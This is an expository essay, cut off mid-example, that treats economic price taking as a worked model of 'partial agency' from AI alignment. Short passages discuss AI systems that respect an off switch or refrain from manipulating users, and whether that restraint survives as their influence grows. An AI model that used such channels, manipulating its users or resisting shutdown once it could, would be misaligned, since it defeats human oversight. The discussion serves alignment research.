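# Price takers and price setters as a model of partial agency

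## Price takers, price setters and partial agency

In economics, a price taker is a buyer or seller who decides how much to trade and treats the market price as given. A price setter, also called a price maker, takes into account how its own trading affects the price. Partial agency is a broader concept from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A partial agent optimizes through some of its effects on the world and treats other effects as fixed. The price taker is a case of partial agency that economists have worked out in detail. They can calculate how large the neglected effect is, what a seller would gain by considering it, and how both change as the seller grows.

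A wheat farmer and a company that is the sole supplier of a medicine both choose how much to produce to make as much profit as they can, but only the farmer treats the price as fixed. The farmer in OpenStax's *Perfect Competition and Why It Matters* learns the going price of wheat from a computer or the radio, and would lose every sale to competitors by asking a penny more. The farmer therefore only has to compare that price with the cost of growing another bushel. The medicine company has no going price to look up because its output is the whole supply, and it has to accept a lower price to sell more.

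### The economic terms

A demand curve shows how much buyers would purchase at each price, and it normally slopes downward because they buy more when the price is lower. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Marginal revenue is the change in a seller's total revenue from selling one more unit. Abraham-Frois explains in *Price Setting and Price Taking* that the farmer and the monopolist both maximize profit by expanding output until marginal cost rises to meet marginal revenue. They differ in how much revenue the last unit brings in.

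The farmer's marginal revenue equals the price, but the medicine company's is lower. Suppose the company sells 100 packs a day at 10 dollars each, and could sell 101 if it lowered the price for everyone to 9.95. The extra pack brings in 9.95 dollars, but the company receives five cents less on each of the other 100, a loss of 5 dollars. Its marginal revenue is therefore 4.95 dollars. If a pack costs 7 dollars to make, the company will not make the extra one. A farmer who could sell one more unit at 9.95, with the same cost, would produce it.

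The five-cent fall is the company's price effect, the change in the market price that its own quantity causes. The size of a price effect depends on how buyers respond to prices. Economists usually measure that response by the elasticity of demand, as CORE Econ's *Firms and markets for goods and services* notes. Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity demanded for a one percent change in price. In the example, a half-percent price cut raises sales by one percent, so the elasticity is 2 (economists often drop the minus sign). When elasticity is high, a seller can sell much more by cutting the price slightly.

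A seller's control over price depends on the elasticity of demand for its own product, which can differ enormously from the elasticity of market demand. People buy roughly the same amount of bread when wheat becomes a little more expensive, so demand for wheat as a whole is not very elastic, but demand for one farm's wheat is almost infinitely elastic because buyers can get the same grain from other farms. The farmer therefore has practically no market power, which is the ability to gain by moving the price away from marginal cost. Firms with fewer competitors have more market power and earn higher margins, as CORE Econ observes.

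All the growers and buyers together still determine the price of wheat through their decisions. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium, a price at which the total quantity that price takers choose to produce equals the quantity buyers want. Each farmer treats this price as given, even though every farmer's decisions contribute a little to it.

A seller is a price setter if it takes its own effect on the price into account when it makes decisions. The term can mislead, because a seller who announces a price may have no power over it. Albrecht's *I don’t care who sets the price* illustrates this with two firms that make identical products and post their prices at the same moment. Customers go to the cheaper firm, so the two undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost and neither makes a profit, which is the same outcome that price takers would have produced. Conversely,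 the medicine company could ship its packs to an auction, never name a price, and still be a price setter, provided it considered how its shipments would affect the bids.

### Partial agency

The alignment side of the comparison comes from Abram Demski's post *Partial Agency* (2019). Demski started from the idea of a "myopic" AI system, a term the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had used for a system that considers only how best to answer the current question and ignores longer-term consequences. Demski saw the same pattern in many cases that have little to do with time. In each, an agent could improve its result through several channels, but it optimizes through some of them and treats the others as fixed. A full agent would optimize through every channel. A follow-up post, *Defining Myopia* (2019), describes full agency as an extreme and perhaps imaginary limit.

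One of Demski's examples is belief. When someone's belief doesn't match the world, they can revise the belief or change the world. A person who wrongly believes that a shop is closed could make the belief true by locking the door. Any accuracy score that compares belief with fact would improve equally either way. Yet people who are trying to find out the truth adjust only the belief, and designers of prediction software want their programs to do the same. Demski accepts that such a program may miss chances to raise its accuracy, and thinks its users should want this.

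Nash equilibrium in game theory is another example. Each player's strategy is the best available when the others' strategies are held fixed. But if the others know a player's strategy and respond to it, that strategy affects the player's payoff both directly and through their responses. The payoff is then U(s, e), where s is the strategy the player follows and e is the strategy the others expect. In equilibrium, the player picks the s that maximizes U(s, e) with e fixed, and the expectation is correct, so e = s. A full agent would recognize that the expectation depends on the strategy, and would maximize U(s, s) instead.

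The two can give different answers. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. A player can win by going straight more often than the equilibrium calculation recommends, as long as the opponent knows this and swerves. Demski also calls this pattern a "stop-gradient", after an instruction in machine-learning software that prevents a training process from improving its score along a chosen path.

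A seller's decision has the same form. Quantity affects profit directly through the number of units sold and indirectly through the price. A price taker chooses the best quantity while treating the price as fixed, and in competitive equilibrium the actual price matches the one assumed. A monopolist also accounts for how the quantity changes the price.

Demski is interested in partial agency because of its relevance to AI safety. He also counts an AI system as a partial agent if it respects its off switch or refrains from manipulating the people it works for, since it leaves alone some channels that might serve its goals. For a long time he expected such designs to fail, because competition, evolution or its own reasoning should eventually lead an agent to use any channel that gets it more of what it wants.

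Against that expectation stands the fact that partial agency is everywhere, and Demski calls the conflict the partial agency paradox. A process that selects for success through some channels only would seem to be blind to whatever happens in the others. Why would a full agent not come along, use them all and do better? (His tentative answer is that learning processes favor partial agency by default.)

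For a single seller, full optimization earns more than price taking. A price setter can always choose the quantity that a price taker would have chosen, so accounting for its effect on the price cannot reduce its profit, at least while its rivals keep their quantities unchanged.

*On the incentive for price‐taking behavior* describes a "Naiver's Paradox" in a market of a few firms with the same product and the same costs, where a naive price taker does no worse than its more strategic competitors and sometimes better. All the firms sell at the same price, and the price taker has chosen the most profitable quantity at that price, so no firm with the same costs can earn more. Its competitors hold back output to keep the price up, and the price taker sells its larger output at that higher price. According to the paper, the price taker may also gain in absolute terms when there are many firms.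 This could happen, for example, if competitors who expect its large output reduce their own, much as a driver in the game of chicken swerves for an opponent known to go straight.

This means that a seller who accounts for one more way its output affects its profit, but ignores others, will not necessarily earn more. Demski's puzzle remains, because a full agent would also account for its rivals' reactions, and could deliberately choose the price taker's quantity if that were most profitable.

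### How the two vocabularies match

The correspondence that the rest of the comparison relies on is as follows.

| In a market | In terms of partial agency |
|---|---|
| Quantity | What the agent optimizes |
| Price | What the agent holds fixed |
| Price effect | The influence that the agent leaves out |
| Market share | The agent's size relative to what it affects |
| Price taker | A partial agent |
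| Monopolist | A full agent on this one channel |

Market share is an imperfect stand-in for size. A seller with half the market has little control over the price if its customers can easily switch to something else.

The last row includes the words "on this one channel" because a monopolist is still partial in other respects. The textbook monopolist accounts for its effect on the price but takes as given the absence of competitors and the demand curve, which it might shift by advertising. Abraham-Frois mentions monopolists who produce more than they would under the profit rule to keep competitors from entering. These monopolists are optimizing through a channel that the simpler monopolist ignores.

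In Abraham-Frois's account of monopsony, a market with a single buyer, a firm is both a price setter and a price taker. It considers its effect on the price it pays suppliers but treats the price of its own product as fixed. So it makes little sense to ask whether a firm is a partial agent without naming the channel.

In both literatures, though for different reasons, the partial agent is also often the one other people would prefer. Demski wants predictors that fit their beliefs to the world without trying to influence it. Economists object to prices above marginal cost because they prevent worthwhile trades. In the example above, the company does not make a pack that costs 7 dollars to produce, even though a buyer would have paid 9.95 dollars for it.

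In machine learning, *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) compares a firm to a price taker if it fits its predictive model to people's behavior as it stands. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) adds that a firm that can gain from changing that behavior is like a price maker. Neither work discusses partial agency by name, and Demski's post does not mention price takers. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an alignment post by Treutlein and Hudson from January 2023, cites both Demski and the 2022 paper. Its model includes traders whose weight in a market is too small to influence the market's forecast much, though the post does not call them price takers.

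### Restrained, or only small?

Whether the analogy is reassuring depends on why price takers leave the price alone. A Macmillan textbook defines a price-taking producer as one whose actions cannot affect the market price, and adds that such a producer treats the price as given "as a result". On this account, the wheat farmer leaves the price alone because he cannot change it, not out of restraint. If the same farmer came to own every wheat field in the country, nothing in how he makes decisions would stop him from raising prices.

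Other sellers could gain by changing the price but behave like price takers anyway. Abraham-Frois notes that publicly owned enterprises often price at marginal cost, even where they are monopolies and even though this may leave them with a deficit.

A small seller's behavior does not reveal whether it would exploit influence over the price if it had more. Suppose two farms each have a ten-thousandth of the market, and one owner would exploit any influence over the price while the other has resolved never to do so. They will plant almost the same acreage, because counting such a small effect hardly changes the best decision. Their choices will differ noticeably only if the farms grow. The same difficulty arises with Demski's AI examples. A system that does not manipulate the people it advises may treat their opinions as fixed however much influence it has, or it may have too little influence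 for manipulation to be worthwhile. While its influence stays small, its conduct could look the same in both cases.

It is easy to misapply evidence about small traders to large ones in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), much of the evidence that these markets forecast well comes from platforms such as the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which capped each trader's stake in a market at a few thousand dollars. PredictIt's limit in 2025 was 3,500 dollars. Newer platforms allow some participants positions of several million. Under the old caps, a single trader could barely move the price, so it was reasonable to assume that no one could. The capped markets' good record is therefore weak evidence about what the same traders would do with a thousand times the money.

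## The effect a price taker leaves out of its decision

A price taker and a price setter with the same costs and the same customers choose different quantities solely because of one term in the calculation of profit.

### The two rules

Let q be the quantity a seller produces, p the price and C(q) the total cost of producing q. Marginal cost is the derivative C′(q), the rate at which total cost rises with quantity. A price taker's profit is p·q − C(q), with p a constant. At the most profitable quantity a small change in q no longer alters profit, so the derivative is zero:

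p − C′(q) = 0, or **p = C′(q)**

A small bakery in CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* follows this rule. Baguettes sell for 2.35 euros everywhere in the city. The bakery can make 120 a day at a marginal cost of 1.50 euros each, and another 60 overnight at 2.60 euros each. Each of the first 120 adds 85 cents to profit, while each overnight baguette would lose 25 cents, so the bakery makes 120. If the price rose above 2.60 euros, it would make all 180.

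For a price setter the price depends on the quantity, so profit is p(q)·q − C(q). The derivative now has an extra term:

p(q) + q·p′(q) − C′(q) = 0, or **p(q) + q·p′(q) = C′(q)**

Here p′(q) is the change in price from selling one more unit. It is negative, and it is multiplied by q because the lower price applies to every unit sold. For the medicine company, the product was the five cents lost on each of 100 packs.

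The two rules differ only by the term q·p′(q). At the price taker's chosen quantity, p − C′(q) is zero, so the price setter's marginal profit equals the neglected term. Since this term is negative, a seller who starts to count it will find that cutting output raises profit.

### One market under both rules

Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, with the price in dollars, and a single seller can produce q units at a total cost of q²/2. Its marginal cost is q, so the tenth unit costs about 10 dollars to produce and the fiftieth about 50.

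If the seller takes the price as given, it produces until P = q. Since demand is P = 100 − q, it makes 50 units and the price is 50 dollars. If the seller accounts for its effect on the price, its rule changes. Each extra unit lowers the price by a dollar, so p′(q) = −1 and the rule becomes (100 − q) − q = q. It then makes 33.3 units at a price of 66.7 dollars.

The table also shows consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers would have paid for their units minus what they do pay.

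| | Price taking | Price setting |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 50 | 33.3 |
| Price | 50 | 66.7 |
| Seller's profit | 1,250 | 1,667 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,250 | 556 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,222 |

The seller gains 417 dollars by counting its effect on the price, and the buyers lose 694. Nobody gets the remaining 278 dollars, which economists call a deadweight loss. The loss comes from 16.7 units that the seller does not make even though buyers value them at more than they cost to make.

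The price-taking column would be the same if a hundred small farms, each with costs of 50q², replaced the sole seller, so its figures don't depend on the perhaps artificial assumption that a sole seller ignores its effect on the price.

When a seller starts to take its effect on the price into account, the first units it withholds add the most to its profit and waste the least. If it cuts output from 50 units to 49, its profit rises by 48.50 dollars and the buyers lose 49.50, so their combined gain falls by only one dollar. The loss is small because the fiftieth unit was worth hardly more than it cost to make, but the seller's profit rises sharply because the higher price applies to the 49 units that remain. Near 33.3 units, withholding one more unit brings the seller almost nothing and wastes more than 30 dollars.

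### The Lerner index

The usual measure of the gap between price and marginal cost is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner introduced in 1934 while still a graduate student. It expresses the gap as a share of the price. The price setter's rule can be rearranged as P − C′ = −q·p′(q). Dividing both sides by P turns the right-hand side into one over the elasticity of demand for the seller's product:

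**(P − C′)/P = 1/elasticity**

In the example, the price setter charges 66.7 dollars and its marginal cost is 33.3 dollars, so the index is 0.5. Raising the price by one dollar, or 1.5 percent, reduces sales by one unit, or 3 percent. The elasticity is therefore 2, and its reciprocal is 0.5, the same as the index.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a monopolist never produces where the elasticity of demand is below 1, because selling another unit there would reduce its revenue. In the example, this rules out any price below 50 dollars.

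The formula holds only for a seller that follows the price setter's rule. In the price-taking column, price equals marginal cost, so the index is zero, although elasticity there is 1. Elasticity indicates what a seller could gain by changing the price, while the gap between price and marginal cost measures how far the seller has changed it. A monopolist that behaves as a price taker therefore has an index of zero even though it could raise its price.

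The distinction matters when someone infers the index from elasticity instead of measuring costs. Elzinga and Mills, in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, describe a 1995 case in which the US Department of Justice argued that Kodak had market power in photographic film. The department's economist estimated the elasticity of demand for Kodak's film at 2 and concluded from the formula that the price was twice the short-run marginal cost. That conclusion assumes that Kodak was already charging its most profitable price. If Kodak had been holding its price below that level, it would have faced the same elasticity from the same customers, but the gap between price and marginal cost would have been smaller.

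The court rejected the department's argument for a different reason. Kodak had to recover very large expenses that were not part of the cost of one more roll of film. A firm with high fixed costs may need to charge more than marginal cost just to stay in business, which Elzinga and Mills consider the index's most important limitation.

### The general form

The seller's neglected term is an instance of something that can happen in any optimization. Let x be what an agent chooses, y something in the world that depends on x, and R the agent's payoff. The payoff is R(x, y(x)), because x affects it directly and also through y. By the chain rule, the full derivative is

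**dR/dx = ∂R/∂x + (∂R/∂y)·(dy/dx)**

The first part is the effect of x on the payoff with y held fixed. The second is the effect of y on the payoff, multiplied by the effect of x on y. A partial agent leaves out the second part. For a seller, x is the quantity q and y is the price p(q). A one-dollar price rise earns the seller q more dollars, so ∂R/∂y is q. Since dy/dx is p′(q), the second part is q·p′(q).

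Nash equilibrium fits the same form, with the other players' expectation in place of y. So does a common way of training neural networks, according to *Partial Agency*. A network's internal settings affect its error directly, through its answer to the current question, and might also affect it indirectly, by changing the data in later questions. Training on one example at a time adjusts the settings for the direct effect only.

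A partial agent can be right about the current value of y. Suppose it starts at x₀ and correctly observes y(x₀). It makes a small change in x that would raise its payoff if y stayed the same. Then y moves, and the agent observes the new value and looks for another improvement. It stops when ∂R/∂x is zero. At that point, the actual value of y matches the value the agent assumes. For a price taker, this point is the competitive equilibrium.

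An agent that follows this procedure can lose profit at every step. Suppose the seller in the example starts at 33.3 units, where its profit is 1,667 dollars. The price is 66.7 dollars and its marginal cost is 33.3, so producing more looks profitable. When it expands to 36.7 units, the price falls to 63.3 and its profit drops to 1,650. Each further expansion also looks profitable at the current price, so the seller continues until it reaches 50 units, where its profit is 1,250.

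The seller reaches 50 units only if it changes its quantity in small enough steps. If it jumped straight to the best quantity for the current price, it would go from 40 units, where the price is 60 dollars, to 60 units. The price would then fall to 40 dollars, the seller would return to 40 units, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely.

A seller also loses money by counting an effect that does not exist. Suppose the price is fixed at 50 dollars, but the seller believes that each unit it withholds will raise the price by a dollar. It cuts output to 33.3 units, expecting to sell each for 66.7 dollars. It receives only 50 dollars for each, and its profit is 1,111 dollars instead of the 1,250 it could have made.

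Partial agency can also be a matter of degree. If the seller counts only half of its effect on the price, it produces 40 units and makes a profit of 1,600 dollars. It gets most of the extra profit that full price setting would bring, but the deadweight loss is 100 dollars instead of 278.

### When the omission costs nothing

An agent loses nothing, to first order, by dropping the second part of the derivative if its expected value is zero:

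E[(∂R/∂y)·(dy/dx)] = 0

The agent's payoff is what it would get if y stayed fixed, plus the change caused by y moving. For a small step, that change is the size of the step times (∂R/∂y)·(dy/dx). If this product averages to zero over everything the agent is unsure about, a full agent with the same information would expect the same slope and take the same step. The result holds "to first order", meaning that it covers small steps, and effects that grow with the square of the step may remain.

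A trader who must trade 100 shares tomorrow may not yet know whether to buy or sell. If today's order pushes tomorrow's price up by one cent, the trader will gain a dollar if selling and lose a dollar if buying. If the two are equally likely, and the push would be the same in both cases, the trader can ignore it when deciding on today's order. Once the trader knows which way tomorrow's trade will go, the push can no longer be ignored.

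This holds for a trader of any size. A large trader who moved the price by a dollar could gain or lose 100 dollars, but the average would still be zero. Ignorance can therefore make a powerful agent behave like a partial one, at least until it learns more.

An ordinary seller always benefits from a higher price, so ∂R/∂y, which equals q, never averages out to zero. The term the seller leaves out is negligible only if its output hardly moves the price, as when it is one of many sellers.

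The condition is sufficient for ignoring y but not necessary. An agent might ignore y because its designers gave it no reason to care about it, even where the expected gain from using that channel is large. The same formula covers systems that ignore the future, if y stands for later rewards. When each step into the future counts a tenth as much as the one before, a reward three steps away counts a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so leaving it out changes little.

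### Why the total is higher when the seller ignores its effect

In the example, price taking produces a larger total even though the seller ignores a real effect, because that effect is a transfer between the seller and the buyers. At 33.3 units, another unit would cost 33.3 dollars to make and a buyer would value it at 66.7. The price setter doesn't make it because selling it would lower the price of the other units by a dollar each. The seller would lose that money, but the buyers of those units would gain the same amount. A price taker compares only the extra unit's value with its cost, and the difference between them is the amount the unit adds to the total.

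In the 1930s, it was not obvious to economists why price should equal marginal cost. Elzinga and Mills quote Paul Samuelson's recollection that in 1935 nobody at Chicago or Harvard could tell him exactly why. They credit Lerner with moving attention from the monopolist's profits to the worthwhile output that a monopolist fails to produce.

CORE Econ finds the same result in its bread market. The bakeries sell 5,000 loaves at 2 euros each, and the last loaf costs 2 euros to make and is worth 2 euros to its buyer. No further trade would benefit both sides, so the total surplus is as large as it can be.

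A monopolist that could charge every buyer a different price would also produce 50 units, because an extra sale would no longer lower the price of the others and the term q·p′(q) would disappear from its calculation. The MIT notes call this perfect price discrimination and state that it can maximize total welfare. In the example, the seller would collect the whole 2,500 dollars and buyers would get no surplus. An agent with more control can therefore cause less waste and still leave everyone else worse off.

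For an entire economy, the corresponding result is the first welfare theorem. It holds that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means that no rearrangement could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list its main conditions:

- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a trade.
- Competition is perfect, so everyone takes prices as given.
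- Trading itself costs nothing.
- Everyone has full information.

To prove this, suppose that some rearrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, the person who gains could not have afforded their new bundle of goods, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought it and spent the difference on something else they wanted. The rearrangement must therefore be worth more in total, at those prices, than what people had. But firms have already chosen the production plans that are worth most at those prices, so the economy cannot produce it.

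The last step of the proof requires price taking. In the example, the price setter charges 66.7 dollars, and at that price additional units would be worth more than they cost to make. It doesn't make them because doing so would lower the price. More valuable production is therefore possible, so the proof fails.

Efficiency in this sense is a modest standard, since one person could own nearly everything in an efficient economy. Efficiency also depends on the other conditions. For example, a price taker whose factory pollutes a river will produce too much because the price doesn't include the damage.

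### Markets as gradient ascent

The welfare theorem describes an economy already in equilibrium. A related argument about how an economy might reach equilibrium compares the firms in a market to the parts of a neural network during training. A network's parameters are spread over many layers, each feeding the next. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how the final score depends on each parameter, works backward from the output through the layers, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule.

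Prices in a supply chain follow the same arithmetic. Suppose a mill turns wheat into flour and a bakery turns flour into bread, and ignore their other costs. Bread sells for 2 dollars a kilo, and at the margin another kilo of flour yields 1.5 kilos of bread, so a price-taking bakery will pay up to 3 dollars for it. At that price, if another kilo of wheat yields 0.8 kilos of flour, the mill will pay up to 2.40 dollars for the wheat. This is also the value of the 1.2 kilos of bread that the wheat eventually becomes. The price of wheat is therefore the derivative of the value of the final product with respect to wheat, although neither firm has calculated it for the whole chain.

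Suppose the mill can adjust its grinding stones to get a little more flour from the same wheat. At the posted price, each extra kilo raises the mill's profit by 3 dollars, and it raises the value of the final bread by the same amount. The same holds for any adjustment by any firm in the chain, so each firm's private incentive is one component of the gradient of a single overall objective. If all the firms take small steps toward higher profit at posted prices, together they increase that objective, as the layers of a network do when a training program adjusts them by backpropagation.

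Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, extend the price calculation from a single chain to markets with many goods. They study AI systems that make decisions through an internal market, in which simple programs buy and sell the right to act on parts of a problem. A program can use the chain rule to work out what to bid for its inputs from the prices its outputs will sell for, provided that prices are stable enough for a "prevailing price" to exist. The proposal is theoretical, and its training method shifts wealth toward successful programs instead of using backpropagation. They acknowledge that a blind search through large numbers of such programs would be inefficient compared with backpropagation.

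The comparison with backpropagation is exact only at equilibrium. While supply and demand are out of balance, prices may differ from the derivatives they are supposed to match. Small steps can also lead to a local peak, which only a large change would improve on.

The correspondence fails when a firm takes its own effect on the price into account. Suppose the mill is the only one in the region and the elasticity of demand for its flour is 2. Flour sells for 3 dollars a kilo, but another kilo adds only 1.50 dollars to the mill's revenue, because selling it lowers the price of all the other flour. The mill will therefore pay no more than 1.20 dollars for a kilo of wheat that is worth 2.40 dollars in bread. At that lower price, farmers grow less wheat, even if they are all price takers. The equivalent in a neural network would be a layer that halved the derivative before passing it back, so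 that every earlier layer received the wrong derivative.

The single-seller example shows the same break. The total surplus from q units is 100q − q², and its slope is 100 − 2q. A price taker sees this same slope when it compares price with marginal cost, while a price setter sees 100 − 3q. Between 33.3 and 50 units the two slopes have opposite signs, so any change in output within that range that raises the seller's profit lowers the total surplus. The price taker's first step, from 33.3 to 36.7 units, cost it about 17 dollars of profit and raised the total surplus by 100 dollars.

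Partial agents do not generally optimize a common objective. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, Demski gives evolution as another example of partial agency. Natural selection favors genes that reproduce more than their rivals, so a gene can spread by reducing its rivals' reproduction as well as by helping its carriers. Selection can therefore make a whole population worse off, and in extreme cases drive it extinct. Evolution has no equivalent of a market price, which shows each participant what its output is worth to the others at the margin.

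## How the gain from influencing prices shrinks with size

The sole seller in the example raised its profit by a third when it began to account for its effect on the price. A smaller seller would gain much less. If the sole seller is split into n equal firms, each has a cost of n·q²/2 for q units and therefore a marginal cost of nq. As with the hundred small farms, price taking still leads to a total of 50 units and a price of 50 dollars, so each firm produces 50/n units and earns a profit of 1,250/n dollars.

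### What one firm gains

Suppose that one firm starts to count its effect on the price, while the others go on making 50/n units each. Economists call the demand left for one seller, after subtracting the other sellers' supply, its residual demand. The other firms make 50 − 50/n units, so the price this firm can get is

p = 50 + 50/n − q

Each extra unit still lowers the price by a dollar. The price setter's rule becomes (50 + 50/n − q) − q = nq, which gives

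q = 50(n + 1)/(n(n + 2))

The firm now earns 1,250(n + 1)²/(n²(n + 2)). Dividing this by the price taker's profit of 1,250/n leaves 1 + 1/(n(n + 2)), so by counting its effect on the price the firm raises its profit by a share of

**1/(n(n + 2))**

| Number of firms | Cut in the firm's output | Rise in the price (dollars) | Rise in the firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 16.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25 | 12.5% |
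| 10 | 8.3% | 0.42 | 0.83% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.005 | 0.01% |

A firm with 1% of the market earns $12.50 as a price taker. It would earn an eighth of a cent more if it took its own effect on the price into account.

The term that the price taker neglects, q·p′(q), shrinks in proportion to the firm's size. At 50/n units it is 50/n dollars, or 1/n of the price, so a firm with a tenth of the market overestimates its marginal revenue by 5 dollars and a firm with a hundredth by 50 cents. The gain from correcting this error shrinks faster, because a smaller error also calls for a smaller correction. The firm cuts its output by a fraction 1/(n + 2) and saves at most 1/n of the price on each unit withheld. The gain depends on the product of these two fractions, so for large n it shrinks with the square of the firm's size.

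Most of the benefit goes to the firm's competitors. When a firm with a tenth of the market holds back 0.42 units, the price rises by 42 cents, and the nine others collect another 18.75 dollars without doing anything. The firm itself gains 1.04 dollars. (Firms that hold back together gain far more than any of them could alone.)

### The markup when every firm counts its effect

If all n firms count their own effects, the market settles at a Cournot equilibrium, a set of quantities at which each seller's choice is best for it while the other sellers' quantities stay fixed. Each firm's markup, measured by the Lerner index, is still one over the elasticity of demand for its own product, and in this setting that elasticity is easy to find. A firm with a tenth of the market has to raise its own output by 10 percent to raise the total by 1 percent, so its own elasticity is ten times that of the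 market. In general,

**(P − C′)/P = market share/elasticity of market demand**

In the example, the Cournot price is 60 dollars with two firms, 52.38 with ten and 50.25 with a hundred. The deadweight loss falls from 278 dollars with one firm to 100 dollars with two, less than 6 dollars with ten and about 6 cents with a hundred.

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot (1838) analyzed markets with one seller, two sellers and any number of sellers before turning to "unlimited competition", where each seller's output is too small to noticeably affect the price, and the price equals marginal cost. This follows from the formula, because the markup goes to zero as shares do, as long as the elasticity of market demand does not also go to zero. The result also requires sellers to decide independently. Cournot stressed this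 condition for two sellers, since an agreement between them would restore the monopoly outcome.

### Markets with very many traders

However large n is, 1/(n(n + 2)) remains above zero, so a seller who optimizes fully will always depart slightly from price taking in this market. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, pointed out that economists had long overlooked this problem. They assumed that each participant had a negligible influence, but their models had finitely many participants, so an individual's influence could not be exactly zero.

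Aumann's solution was to have one trader for every point on a line from 0 to 1. Total supply and demand are then integrals over the line, and changing the value at a single point leaves an integral unchanged. This requires that the market have no "atoms", meaning individual traders who each account for a positive fraction of the whole. A trader in such a market makes the same decision whether they take prices as given or optimize fully.

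The main theorem in Aumann's paper is about the core of a market, which is the set of outcomes that no group of traders could improve on for all its members by trading only among themselves. This definition doesn't involve prices or assume that anyone takes them as given. Yet with a continuum of traders, the core consists of exactly the outcomes that price taking would produce, while with finitely many it usually contains others too. Aumann warned that the model does not fit markets with participants like General Motors, and suggested modeling such markets with a mixture of negligible and individually significant traders.

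Real markets are finite, so the practical question is whether the incentive to influence prices becomes small as they grow. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied consumers who trade goods they already own. A consumer can try to get a better price by acting as if their demand were different from what it is, and in a finite market this usually pays. Postlewaite and Roberts proved that the most any one consumer can gain this way goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided one of two conditions holds:

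- The economy grows by replication, so that every new group of consumers is an exact copy of the original group.
- The growing economy approaches a limit at which the equilibrium price responds continuously, so that a slight change in demand cannot make the price jump.

Without such a condition, a tiny trader can move the price across almost its whole range. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, gives an example that works for any number of buyers. Suppose there are a million buyers and a million units for sale. All but one of the buyers want a single unit and would pay up to a dollar for it. The last buyer wants 2 − p units at a price of p dollars. At a price of one dollar, the last buyer takes one unit and everything sells. But if this buyer claims to want only one unit and to value it at a cent, the price has to fall to a cent or less for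 everything to sell, because the other buyers won't take a second unit at any price.

Watt's remedy is a condition called strong monotonicity. With a single good, this means demand must always change with the price at some minimum rate or faster. One participant's effect on the price then shrinks at least as fast as the number of participants grows. Variety among buyers can have the same effect. If each buyer wants one unit and their valuations are spread evenly between zero and one dollar, a single buyer can move the price only from one valuation to the next. With a million buyers, that gap averages about a millionth of a dollar.

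Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned the idea into a test for market rules. Rules are strategy-proof if participants can never gain by misreporting what they want, but few rules that economists would otherwise like to use meet this standard. Azevedo and Budish's weaker test requires that honest reporting be best for someone who regards prices as unaffected by their own report, and nearly best for everyone once the market is large enough.

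The test assumes that a participant is uncertain what others will report, so a coincidence like a million identical valuations is unlikely. According to Watt, it guarantees that the gain from misreporting falls at nearly the rate of one over the square root of the number of participants, so 100 times as many participants cuts the upper limit on the gain about tenfold. Under strong monotonicity, Watt's own bound falls about a hundredfold. Both limits apply to broad classes of markets, and the gain can fall faster in a particular market, as in the seller example, where 100 times as many firms cuts the relative gain about ten-thousandfold.

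Under some market rules, bidders can gain from influencing the price they pay, however large the market is. In an auction where each winner pays its own bid, a bidder that values a unit at 10 dollars gains by bidding less, even among a million others, because its bid determines what it pays. A small bidder hardly affects what it pays if all winners pay the same price.

### Why market share can mislead

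Market share is the right measure of size in the Cournot formula, but the formula assumes that competitors keep their quantities fixed. Suppose two firms make the same product at a constant cost of 20 dollars a unit, and demand is again P = 100 − Q. In a Cournot equilibrium each makes 26.7 units and the price is 46.7 dollars. If the firms post prices instead, and each can serve the whole market, the undercutting in Albrecht's example brings the price down to 20 dollars, although each firm still has half the market.

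Economists call the price-posting model Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who criticized Cournot's book in a review. Magnan de Bornier argues in his history of the *Cournot-Bertrand Debate* that the now standard account misreads both men. Each firm in this model fully considers what it could gain by charging more, but it would lose every customer if it charged more than its competitor.

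Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, reserve "perfectly competitive" for price-taking equilibria in which nobody could actually move the price. They find that such equilibria can exist with a finite number of participants. A firm can therefore have no influence on the price either because its market share is infinitesimal or because a competitor could replace all of its sales.

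Residual demand covers both cases. When a firm cuts its output and the price begins to rise, two responses limit the rise. Buyers purchase less and competitors produce more. Write s for the firm's market share, ε for the elasticity of market demand and η for the elasticity of the competitors' supply, which is the percentage by which they raise their output when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of the firm's residual demand is (ε + (1 − s)η)/s. A firm that takes both responses into account will therefore choose the markup

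**(P − C′)/P = s/(ε + (1 − s)η)**

Cournot's assumption of fixed quantities sets η to zero, which recovers the earlier formula. In Bertrand competition η is infinite at any price above cost, so the markup is zero for any share below 100 percent. Between these extremes, a smaller firm can have more market power than a larger one. A firm with half the market has a markup of about 8 percent of the price if the demand elasticity is 1 and its competitors' supply elasticity is 10. A firm with a tenth of the market has a markup of 20 percent if the demand elasticity is 0.5 and its competitors cannot expand.

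The extreme case is a market where buyers need a fixed quantity and competitors are already producing all they can. Suppose buyers need 100 units whatever the price, up to a legal cap of 1,000 dollars a unit. Ten firms can each make 11 units at a cost of 20 dollars a unit. The firms submit bids, and the buyers accept the lowest ones until they have 100 units, then pay every seller the highest accepted bid for each unit.

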